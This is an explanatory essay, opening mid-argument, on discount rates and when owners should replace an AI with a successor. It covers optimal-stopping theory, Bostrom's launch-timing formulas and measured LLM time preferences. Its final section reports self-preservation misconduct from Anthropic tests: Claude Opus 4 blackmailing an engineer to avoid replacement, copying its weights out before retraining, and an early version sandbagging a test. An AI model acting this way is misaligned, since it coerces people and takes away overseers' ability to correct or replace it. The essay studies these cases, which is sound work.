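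Suppose the designers give a shutdown bonus to the agent with γ = 0.99, a 1% chance of shutdown per step and no interest in its successor's work. If the agent loses only one step's reward by trying to prevent or cause a shutdown, the bonus must be worth at least 98 steps of normal reward to stop it from resisting. But if the bonus is worth more than 102 steps, the agent will try to shut down at once. If tampering in either direction also loses the agent another 20 steps' worth of reward, the acceptable range widens to between 58 and 143 steps. The designers would also have to give the bonus only when the successor was better, and they couldn't rely on the incumbent to judge that.

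Mao also wants the agent to value its own existence only as a means to its goal. The agent in the model of seizing control already meets that condition, and it still resists when s is low. Mao accepts that a capable agent could work out that staying on serves its goal, and suggests barring it from treating its own existence as something it can plan to protect. Stopping the agent from evading this ban, for instance by planning to protect "task continuity" instead, is an open problem.

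## Whether a lower discount rate favours stopping or continuing

A patient owner has more reason to switch off an incumbent that delays or endangers its successor, but also more reason to keep running anything whose benefits come later. Economists have a general theorem that more patient people stop later, but its assumptions can fail when there is a successor.

### The theorem

Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, consider the owner of a project that makes money in some periods and loses it in others, perhaps at random. The owner can stop at any time and then gets a final payment. They prove that if this payment is never negative, a more patient owner never stops earlier than a less patient one. Kenneth Arrow and David Levhari proved a simpler version in 1969, for projects with known incomes and no final payment.

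If a project makes money first and loses it later, patient and impatient owners alike stop when the losses begin. If the losses come first, only a patient owner will accept them to reach the gains. For example, suppose an assistant earns 5 this year, will lose 10 next year during a rebuild, and will earn 12 the year after. The owner should keep it beyond this year only if 12γ is more than 10, where γ is the annual discount factor. This requires a discount rate below 20%.

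The owner must be free to stop at any time. Suppose there is no third year, and a contract forces the owner either to quit today or to stay for both years. Staying is worthwhile only if 5 is more than 10γ, so only a very impatient owner stays.

The final payment also matters. Suppose a firm must retire an assistant this year or next, and retiring it costs 20 now but 22 next year because more customers will depend on it by then. Ignoring the assistant's income, the firm should wait only if its discount rate is above 10%. Quah and Strulovici recall a similar example from Amartya Sen, in which a more patient person stops polluting earlier. They claimed the result for any final payment in an earlier draft, *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems* (2009), so the published version is safer to cite.

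### How a successor can reverse it

The theorem compares owners who would get the same G by stopping on the same date. That is reasonable if G is the price of a second-hand machine. But if stopping brings a successor, G is the present value of the successor's work, which is higher for a more patient owner.

Quah and Strulovici can handle some switches from one activity to another by subtracting the new activity's income from the old one's on each date, which leaves nothing to pay out after the switch. They point out that this works only if the new activity's income on a given date doesn't depend on when the owner switched, so it doesn't work when the incumbent delays its successor.

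Suppose the incumbent earns 1 a year for ever. The owner could sell it for 12, or could switch it off and use its chips to build a successor that earns 1.5 a year, starting five years after the switch-off. With continuous discounting, the options are worth:

| Discount rate | Keep the incumbent | Sell it | Switch it off and build the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 12 | 23.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 12 | 9.1 |

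If selling is the only alternative, the patient owner keeps the incumbent and the impatient one sells, as the theorem predicts. The choices reverse if building the successor is the only alternative, with the patient owner switching the incumbent off and the impatient one keeping it. The successor's income starts later, so halving the discount rate multiplies its value by 2.6 but only doubles the incumbent's.

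A successor doesn't always reverse the result. Suppose that each year the owner is offered a new model that will earn either 3 or 4 a year forever, with equal probability, and can switch only once. If the incumbent earns 1 a year and this year's offer is a 3, the owner should wait for a 4 if γ is above 0.8 (a discount rate below 25%). A lower discount rate raises the value of taking the 3, but it raises the value of waiting for a 4 by more, so a more patient owner keeps the incumbent longer.

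### When the owner also sets the pace

Quah and Strulovici give a counterexample in which the final payment is zero but the owner can choose how fast to work. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which takes a year at normal speed. The first stage earns 1 at normal speed, but at double speed it takes six months and loses a negligible amount. Each of the next nine stages earns 10, and everything after that loses money, so all owners stop after stage ten. A patient owner may rush the first stage to reach the more profitable ones sooner, and so stop earlier than an impatient owner who completes it at normal speed to earn the 1.

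With these numbers, however, an owner takes some of the first stage slowly only if their discount rate is above about 320% a year or below about 2.5%. The quick plan earns less than the slow one for the first six months, which puts off a very impatient owner, and more for the next six. It earns less again in the last six months of year ten, when it has finished and the slow plan is still bringing in money. A very patient owner gives those last months nearly full weight. Lowering the discount rate can therefore favour the quick plan when the rate is high and the slow plan when it is already low. When the difference between two plans' earnings changes sign just once, a lower rate can shift the choice in only one direction.

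Quah and Strulovici restore their result for projects whose income always rises with something the owner can build up, such as the quality of an assistant. A more patient owner then invests more in the assistant and keeps it longer. The result can still fail if stopping brings a large payment. For example, a patient owner might have the assistant build its successor and retire it once the successor is ready, while an impatient owner leaves it serving customers indefinitely.

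The discount rate may also vary with events. Suppose a project costs 1 now and 2 next year, and the year after either gains 21 or loses 4, with equal probability. An investor who halves the weight on each successive year values the project at 0.125 and accepts it. A second investor uses the same weights, except that a loss in the final year gets a weight of a half instead of a quarter. This investor is at least as patient as the first in every outcome, but values the project at −0.375 and refuses it.

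### An immediate gain from stopping: felling a forest

The German forester Martin Faustmann published a formula in 1849 for the value of forest land, which economists use to work out when to fell trees and replant. The owner earns nothing while the trees grow, so the whole reward comes from stopping their growth by felling them.

Suppose the value of the timber is proportional to the square of its age. At 40 years old, it is then growing by 5% a year, and at 100 years old by 2%. An owner who will not replant should fell the trees when their growth rate has dropped to the discount rate. If the owner replants, waiting also delays every later crop. Ignoring planting costs, the best age, t, is the one that maximizes

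t²/(e^(rt) − 1).

| Discount rate | Best age to fell, without replanting | Best age to fell, with replanting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 years | 80 years |
| 5% | 40 years | 32 years |
| 10% | 20 years | 16 years |

A forest owner with a higher discount rate fells earlier. The later crops of trees are a kind of successor, and they are worth more to a patient owner, so they bring felling forward by 20 years at a rate of 2% but only 4 years at 10%. That difference isn't large enough to make the patient owner fell first.

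In Preinreich's chain of machines, by contrast, a higher rate means the owner replaces each machine later. The cases differ because felling trees brings in money at once, while replacing a machine costs money at once and earns it back over several years. An AI model is more like the forest if its owner would sell the chips after switching it off, and more like the machine if the owner would have to pay for a new system.

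### Learning what a system is worth

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options and learns what each is worth only by trying it. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that, if trying one option reveals nothing about the others, the best plan is to give each option an index and always choose the option with the highest index. Peter Whittle gave a simpler proof in 1980 by letting the person retire for a fixed payment. An option's index is the guaranteed income per period that would make retiring exactly as good as trying that option.

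Suppose the incumbent is worth either 1 or 0 per period for ever, at even odds, and that running it for one period reveals which. Retiring it brings a sure 0.6 per period. Trying it first yields only 0.5 on average in the first period, a loss of 0.1. After that, the owner keeps it if it is worth 1 and retires it if it is worth 0, for an average of 0.8, which is 0.2 more than retiring at once. Trying it is therefore worthwhile if

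0.2γ/(1 − γ) > 0.1,

which means that γ must be above one third. The incumbent's index is 1/(2 − γ), or 0.67 if γ is 0.5 and 0.95 if γ is 0.95. A patient owner should therefore try it even if retiring pays almost as much as the best it could turn out to be worth.

Using Whittle's result, Quah and Strulovici prove that a more patient person spends longer on every untested option before settling for a safe one. Patience therefore favours the system that the owner knows less about, which may be the successor. An owner who has run an assistant for years may know that it is worth 0.6 and think the successor equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. The same calculation then favours trying the successor if γ is above one third, provided that the owner can switch back. If the switch is final, the owner should keep the incumbent at any discount rate, because the successor is worth only 0.5 on average. An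 owner who can afford to run both systems can avoid this restriction by testing the successor before switching off the incumbent.

### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Life without superintelligence plays the part of the incumbent, and launching it means stopping. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and that a failed one would kill everybody at once. Launching now is better than never launching if

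(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance of failure. So x can be as high as 97%. If success would raise remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is 33%.

People could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and s the rate at which research reduces the risk of failure. Bostrom's formula says to launch once that risk has fallen to

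(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + s).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this is about 19% with no discounting and 15% at a discount rate of 3%. Bostrom gives the best waits for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today | Wait with no discounting | Wait at 3% | Wait at 3% if life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None | 29.1 years | None |
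| 1% | 80% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 10% | 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

When life is equally good before and after the launch, discounting makes people wait longer. Most of the years they could gain are centuries away, while a failed launch would take away the next few decades. If research makes no progress and the risk is 50%, people who don't discount should launch at once, and people who discount at 3% should never launch.

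If life after the launch is also better, a higher discount rate can shorten the wait instead of lengthening it, because the improvement would begin immediately and impatient people have a reason to hurry. Bostrom's formulas imply that this happens when life becomes better by a factor of more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s, which is 1.23 if research cuts the risk by 10% a year and 3.4 if it cuts it by 1%. For example, if life becomes twice as good and today's risk is 80%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 12.2 years to 10.1 with the faster progress, but lengthens it from 21.9 years to 31.4 with the slower progress.

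Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. This favours building it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before launch, depending on its safety test results. Gan finds that a late pause is better if stronger models make safety research more productive, but an early one is better if continued development is dangerous or makes existing safety knowledge obsolete.

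All these results count only people alive now. Bostrom has said he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, and the paper supports no particular policy. Even so, Clark (2026) summed up its message as "so we should go for it" in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research. In a hostile reply, *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

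Readers on the forum LessWrong raised more specific objections. One was that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. Another was that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to dominate everyone else for ever. If failure were as bad as success is good, the 97% limit would fall to 49%. Several readers said that the paper neglects other ways to extend life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

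The formula behind the 97% limit also gives the same answer if a launch is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, though few people would accept such a launch.

These objections weaken the 97% figure more than the analysis of discounting, but the restriction to living people affects both. A lower discount rate favours launching sooner if only the lifespans of living people count, but it favours waiting if future generations count too, as in Binder's model. In the post that set out that model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than is rational for humanity.

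### Which way each mechanism pushes

In most of these cases, a lower discount rate favours the choice whose benefits come later. The main ways it affects an owner's decision about whether to keep an incumbent are as follows.

| Mechanism | What a lower discount rate favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: the incumbent holds up the successor | Switching off early | The incumbent earns now, while the lost work of the successor lies in the future. |
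| Shared risk: the incumbent could destroy the successor's value | Switching off early | The incumbent's income ends when the successor arrives, but the harm would be permanent. |
| Switching cost: moving to an available successor costs money | Switching to the successor | The owner pays once, at the start, and benefits for years. |
| Learning: running a system reveals its worth | Running the less familiar system, often the newer one | The trial may lose money now, but the owner can use the knowledge in every later period. |
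| Immediate gain from stopping: the owner can sell the chips | Keeping the incumbent | The sale brings in money at once, while the incumbent earns it over time. |

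## Which discount rate to use, and whose

When the current agent delays or endangers its successor, two owners with identical forecasts can disagree about whether to switch it off because they use different discount rates. Philosophers and economists have argued for about a century over which rate is right. If the agent has preferences of its own, its discount rate may also need to be reconciled with the owner's.

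### Is value worth less just because it comes later?

In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. In the 1980s Derek Parfit compared time with distance. An action's effects are often harder to predict when they are far away, but nobody concludes that people matter less by some percentage for every mile.

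Yudkowsky made a similar case in 2008, calculating that someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 should spare one person from torture today even if this meant 168 people would be tortured a century later. He also criticised AI designers who simplify their mathematics by having an agent ignore everything beyond a thousand years, since such an agent would accept the destruction of the galaxy in year 1,001. By the same reasoning, an agent with a five-year horizon would give no weight to a successor due in six years.

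The economist William Nordhaus argued, in the dispute over the Stern Review, that the discount rate should fit the returns people accept on their investments. Robin Hanson, another economist, replied to Yudkowsky that few people give up much now for the distant future, which shows how little they care about it. Such behaviour is good evidence of what people want, but weaker evidence of what an owner owes to the successor's users, who may be different people.

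Viscusi warns in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* that refusing to discount creates anomalies too. A standard example is a health fund that can save one life for every 100 units it spends, now or later, and earns 5% a year on unspent money. If the fund gives equal weight to lives saved now and later, it should never spend anything, because it can save two lives instead of one by waiting about 14 years, four by waiting 28, and so on. An owner with a discount rate of zero has a similar reason never to switch if better successors keep appearing, each would last for ever, and the owner can switch only once.

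The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Yudkowsky objects to discounting welfare just because it comes later, but accepts discounting for investment returns and risk. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, likewise argues that if later people will be richer, we can allow for their wealth directly, without a separate discount rate for time. A firm comparing the revenue from two assistants can therefore discount at a market rate of return whichever side it takes, but the dispute matters when v and V stand for benefits to people.

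Even then, the choice of discount rate may not change the decision. In the earlier example, where an incumbent worth 1 a year delays a successor worth 10 by one year, the owner should switch off the incumbent at any rate below about 18.5%, so Ramsey's zero and an ordinary market return lead to the same choice. In the accident example, with a hazard of 0.5% a year, the break-even rate is only 4.5%. The owner should keep the incumbent at 5% but switch it off at the Stern Review's 0.1%, where its work is worth 4.9 and the expected loss from running it is 246.

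### Discounting for risk

A discount rate based on hazard avoids the moral objection because it reflects doubt about whether the value will ever exist. If the successor's work were guaranteed, an owner who discounts only for risk would give it full weight, while an owner with pure time preference would still discount it. A hazard also keeps the total expected value finite. At 0.1% a year, a successor worth 1 a year for as long as it survives has an expected value of 1,000, even with no other discounting.

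A hazard that the incumbent creates doesn't belong in the discount rate, because the hazard depends on whether the owner switches the incumbent off. An owner who includes it there can easily count it twice.

Suppose the owner in the accident example discounts at 4% for reasons unrelated to the accident risk. The incumbent's work is then worth 4.5 and the expected loss is 5.1, so the owner should switch it off. If the owner also adds the incumbent's 0.5% hazard to the discount rate, the figures become 4.42 and 4.38, and the owner keeps it. This counts the hazard twice, because the expected loss already includes the chance of an accident. The higher rate also reduces the successor's value for a danger that would end when the incumbent is switched off.

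Putting the hazard only in the discount rate would be an even bigger mistake. The successor would then have the same present value under both options and cancel out, as in the baseline, so the owner would keep the incumbent however dangerous it was.

### Choices on which the rate has no effect

In *Robust longterm comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses choices in which the discount rate cancels out. This happens, for instance, when two options each scale the same stream of future value. Suppose an owner can pay for only one of two improvements: a repair that raises the chance of the successor working from 90% to 92%, or a refinement that makes a working successor permanently 1% more productive. If a working successor has a present value of P, the repair is worth 0.02P and the refinement 0.009P. The discount rate changes P but not the ratio of the two values, so every owner should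 choose the repair.

An owner deciding whether to switch off the incumbent usually can't ignore the discount rate. The incumbent's work comes before the successor's, so changing the rate changes their relative value. The baseline gives the same answer at every rate because the successor's value is the same under both options, not because the rate cancels out. The rate does cancel out in Jones's first model, which is closer to the repair example. An owner comparing two ways to protect the successor may therefore be able to ignore the rate.

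### When the owner and the agent discount differently

Suppose a successor will be worth 100 in ten years, but only if the owner switches the current agent off now. If the owner discounts at 5% a year and the agent at 15%, the successor is worth 61.4 today to the owner and 24.7 to the agent. If the agent's remaining work is worth 40 to both, the owner wants to switch the agent off and the agent wants to carry on. They disagree whenever that work is worth between 24.7 and 61.4, even if they share every goal and forecast.

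These figures assume the incumbent would do the remaining work immediately. If it would do the work over the ten years instead, the owner and the agent also discount the work differently, and they disagree when the work is worth between about 4.9 and 8.0 a year.

An agent can also be more patient than its owner. An agent that discounts at 1% values the successor at 90.5. If the incumbent's immediate work is worth 75, this agent would want to shut down while its owner still wanted it running. As a safety measure, training an agent to be impatient therefore removes one conflict with a patient owner and may create another.

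The length of the wait matters as well:

| Wait for the successor | Value to an owner at 5% | Value to an agent at 15% | Width of the range in which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98.8 | 96.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 95.2 | 87.0 | 8.3 |
| 10 years | 61.4 | 24.7 | 36.7 |
| 30 years | 23.1 | 1.5 | 21.6 |

A difference between the owner's and the agent's discount rates hardly matters if the successor is only months away and all its benefits come on arrival. If the benefits continue for years, the two can value the successor very differently even on the day it arrives. For example, a successor that earns 1 a year forever is then worth 20 to the owner and 6.7 to the agent.

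An agent whose job is to serve its owner should use the owner's rate. It doesn't need to know that rate if it leaves the decision to the owner, whose answer will already reflect it. If the agent has goals of its own, the two might instead compromise by averaging their valuations. For a ten-year wait, the average is 43.1, which corresponds to a discount rate of 8.8%. The same method gives 9.8% for one year and 7.2% for thirty years. The compromise rate therefore falls as the wait gets longer, which can make plans unstable.

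### Putting off a planned switch-off

Callender (2022) describes a standard view that a rational person discounts at a constant rate, so if a sweet tomorrow is worth half as much as one today, a sweet the day after should be worth a quarter as much. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, point out that most economists consider inconsistent discount rates irrational, but not positive ones. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, says it is surprisingly difficult to justify common-sense beliefs about which ways of caring about time are rational.

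People's choices tend to fit a different curve, called hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on value t years away is

1/(1 + kt).

A higher k means more impatience. The weight drops quickly at first and then more slowly, so someone may be impatient about the next few months but patient about a similar delay years from now.

Suppose an owner has a k of 1 per year. Running the incumbent for another year brings in 40 at the start of that year, but delays the successor and so loses 100 two years later. Five years before the planned switch-off date, the owner values the 40 at 40/6, or 6.7, and the 100 at 100/8, or 12.5, and so plans to switch the incumbent off. On the date itself, the 40 is no longer discounted and the 100 is worth only 100/3, or 33.3, so the owner postpones the switch-off by a year. The owner changes their mind about four months before the date.

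If the same choice arises every year, the owner may never switch the agent off. Viewed a year in advance, the 40 is worth 20 and the 100 is worth 25, so the owner always plans to switch the agent off next year. An owner with a constant discount rate would avoid this problem, because a two-year delay would reduce the value of the 100 by the same proportion whenever the delay began.

Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that plan reversals come from measuring time from the present instead of from fixed dates, not from the shape of the discount curve. If the owner gave the fifth year a weight of 1/6 and the seventh a weight of 1/8, and kept those weights as time passed, the owner would keep to the original plan. The Treasury's falling discount rates could also cause reversals if officials restarted the schedule at each review.

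Uncertainty about risk can also produce a hyperbolic curve. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1998 proof by Sozou about someone who doesn't know the hazard rate. If that person's beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt).

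Such a person need not reverse the plan, because five years without a disaster are evidence that the hazard is low. Someone who started with a k of 1 should by then give a two-year wait a weight of 6/8 instead of 1/3. The 100 is then worth 75, which is more than the 40, so the owner switches off the agent as planned.

An owner who doesn't trust their own future decisions could make the switch-off hard to postpone, for instance by promising the incumbent's chips to someone else from the planned date. New Zealand Treasury (2024) makes the equivalent point about governments. If they adopted hyperbolic discounting, they would need institutions that make decisions hard to reverse. But a firm commitment is risky if the successor might be late, so the owner may want to allow postponement in that case only.

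An agent that discounts hyperbolically could show the same instability. In January it might accept a shutdown planned for December, then object to it in November. Its owner would have to check its preferences again near the date.

### A safe rate for an AI that assists impatient people

An AI that helps people reach long-term goals has to predict when they will give up. Moore and colleagues consider an app that encourages someone to do physiotherapy. The person can settle for a nearby distraction, such as television, or continue towards a larger but more distant reward. The app can send a reminder that makes them more patient for a while, and it should do so when they would otherwise choose the distraction.

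Hyperbolic discounting makes planning expensive, since the usual step-by-step methods, based on Bellman's equation, no longer work. Moore and colleagues therefore look for a constant discount factor that never makes the app miss a necessary reminder. Suppose the distraction is available at once, and the goal is worth 1 but lies n steps further on. A hyperbolic person takes the distraction if it is worth more than 1/(1 + kn). The app predicts this correctly, or errs towards sending a reminder, if

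γⁿ ≤ 1/(1 + kn).

The strictest case is n = 1, which gives a safe factor of

γ = 1/(1 + k).

Moving both rewards further away makes the person more patient, so the same factor remains safe. A common alternative, e^(−k), is also safe, but it is always lower and so leads to more unnecessary reminders. If k is 1, the first factor is 0.50 and the alternative is 0.37.

The proof assumes that the person acts predictably and that each action always has the same result. The app must also plan as if a reminder made the person completely patient. If it assumed a weaker effect, it might withhold a necessary reminder because it predicted that the reminder wouldn't work. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated problems, the app also had to learn where each action led. The safe constant discount factor did better than a hyperbolic model of the person, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically.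 Small errors in what the app had learned made it miss more reminders when it used the hyperbolic model. When the app was given where each action led, the hyperbolic model did as well as the best possible plan. Moore and colleagues did not test real people or model preference reversal.

A constant yearly discount factor of 0.5 is safe for deciding when an app should send reminders, but not for deciding when to retire the app. Someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per year values 100 units in ten years at 9.1 units today, while the constant factor gives only 0.1. An assistant that used the constant factor to value its successor on that person's behalf would keep itself running far too often.

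### Measuring the time preferences of language models

Researchers usually measure a model's time preferences by asking it to choose between money now and more money later. Results have varied widely. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus*, offered models sums of up to $1,000 at delays of one month to 50 years, and found that all of them discounted more steeply than people do.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would treat as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbolic discount curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

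Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models put considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic discount curve alone doesn't establish this, because a hyperbola with a high discount parameter k gives very little weight to distant value. They also excluded models with inconsistent answers from the main analysis, so their results may make models in general look more coherent than they are.

*EconEvals* (2025) reports a larger set of tests on 16 models, the latest run in January 2026. Each model chose, for a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The experimenters asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and then found the yearly interest rate that best fitted the answers. The overall rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%, and these are some of the results:

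| Model | Overall rate | Rate for a one-month wait | Rate for a five-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% |

A successor due in ten years would keep about two thirds of its value at the lowest overall rate and about a third at the highest, so the choice of model could affect advice about when to replace a system. Gemini's rates fall as the wait gets longer, as hyperbolic discounting would predict. Another possible explanation is that any wait carries a fixed inconvenience, which raises the implied yearly rate most when the wait is short. In one trial, Gemini took $100 now over $105 in a month partly because $5 was not worth the trouble of waiting.

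The answers in *EconEvals* were fairly consistent, and adding a user's name to the question made little difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found less consistent answers. In its tests, with sums below about $100, most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire about small sums and found that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. People's k on this questionnaire is about 0.013 a day, or 4.7 a year, so the models' k was roughly 0.6 to 1.6 a year, a range that includes the value in the switch-off example. Even at 0.6, a year's wait removes over a third of a reward's value, far more than it did for any model in *EconEvals*. The two papers used different models and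 questions, so neither result gives a general discount rate for AI.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, when the money had to arrive within one to five years. Only the six-month option could meet the deadline. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Several leading models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some errors that look like patience may therefore be failures to account for the deadline.

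A model's apparent patience is also easy to change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered Qwen's internal activity as it ran and more than tripled the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when told to favour the future, but only partly adapted their choices to different users.

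*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) notes that most earlier work of this kind uses single questions or short tasks. The money experiments also use hypothetical payments, often to someone else, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would weigh its own remaining work against a successor's.

An owner who asks a model for advice can state a discount rate instead of relying on the model's own. In *EconEvals*, 15 models that were told which interest rate the user wanted followed it in 94% to 100% of their choices. The owner can also ask for the answer at several rates to see whether the decision depends on the rate.

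## How AI models and their developers have behaved when a successor was due

In the model of seizing control, an agent has no reason to resist a successor that would serve its goal equally well. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which an AI model tried to stop such a successor from replacing it.

### The replacement test

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, describes one such test. The testers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that it would soon go offline and a new AI system would replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

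In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that it would soon be replaced by a new AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the values differed. Earlier Claude models also tried blackmail, but less often.

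The scenario was artificial because the testers left the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to senior staff. The 84% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a model would do in an ordinary office. In a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's models, Anthropic explained that such tests are meant to find the most worrying things a model might do if it had the chance, and don't measure how likely that chance is to arise.

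In a June 2025 study, Anthropic found that models from many developers sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's later account of how it changed its training.

The system card also describes a few fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 resisted by copying its weights to an outside server when it was about to be retrained for clearly harmful purposes, such as military work for the Wagner militia. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that an early version could deliberately do badly on a test after learning that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. This matters to an owner who uses test scores to choose between the incumbent and its successor. Anthropic attributed much, but not all, of what Apollo found to a fault that made the early version too ready to follow harmful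 instructions.

### Did the model value staying on for its own sake?

In the earlier notation, a more capable successor that shares the agent's values has an s of at least 1, so an agent that cares only about results should accept replacement however patient it is. The 84% therefore suggests that the model had another goal, perhaps to keep running or to do the work itself.

If the model had cared only about avoiding replacement, the successor's values would have made no difference. They did make a difference, but they can't have raised the blackmail rate by more than 16 percentage points, because it started at 84%. For the same reason, the test can't show how much the successor's values would matter to a model less inclined to blackmail.

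The model may also have doubted the emails. If it expected the successor to be twice as productive but put the chance that the successor shared its values at only 40%, s would be 0.8. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step would then still gain by resisting, if it gave up little by doing so.

Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now favour a different explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical version of the company's account. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In a similar test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem, even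 though the stories weren't about blackmail.

The system card partly supports this view. Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal that the model pursued across situations, and the model nearly always acted openly. So the test is weak evidence of a lasting desire to stay on. This isn't very reassuring for an owner, though, because a model that is acting out a story can still take real actions, such as sending an email.

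### Why the test reveals little about patience

An impatient agent might resort to blackmail too. Suppose an agent expects to go offline tomorrow, gives no weight to its successor's work and considers blackmail as bad as losing one day's work. If blackmail is certain to succeed, staying on is worth γ/(1 − γ) days of work, where γ is the agent's daily discount factor. The agent should therefore try blackmail if γ is above 0.5. With γ just above 0.5, it would give a reward a week away less than 1% of its full weight. If it considered blackmail as bad as losing 100 days' work, γ would have to be above 0.99. The testers didn't know how bad the model considered blackmail, so they couldn't work out its discount factor from its choice.

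The instruction to consider long-term consequences is another problem because it may have made the model act more patiently than it otherwise would. A better test of discounting would drop that instruction and vary how much longer the model could run if it avoided replacement. If the model resisted as often for an extra week as for an extra ten years, its discount rate would probably not explain the resistance.

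### How later models behave

According to *Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test from the June 2025 study.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the earlier failures to gaps in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of this training consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools such as email. To find out what would help, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens, in the table below, are the word fragments developers use to measure text.

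| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

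The last result is the most encouraging. In those examples a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model could not simply have memorised the right response to the test.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A perfect score is therefore stronger evidence of good behavior for Opus 4.5 and its successors, which had no such training. However, the training data for these later models may have included descriptions of the test. This can't explain the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who used models whose original training came before Anthropic published the study.

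Even if a model never resorts to blackmail in 1,000 runs, its true rate of blackmail could be as high as about 0.3%. The German news site heise reported in *Anthropic finds answer* that the problem was now considered solved, but Anthropic says its methods can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

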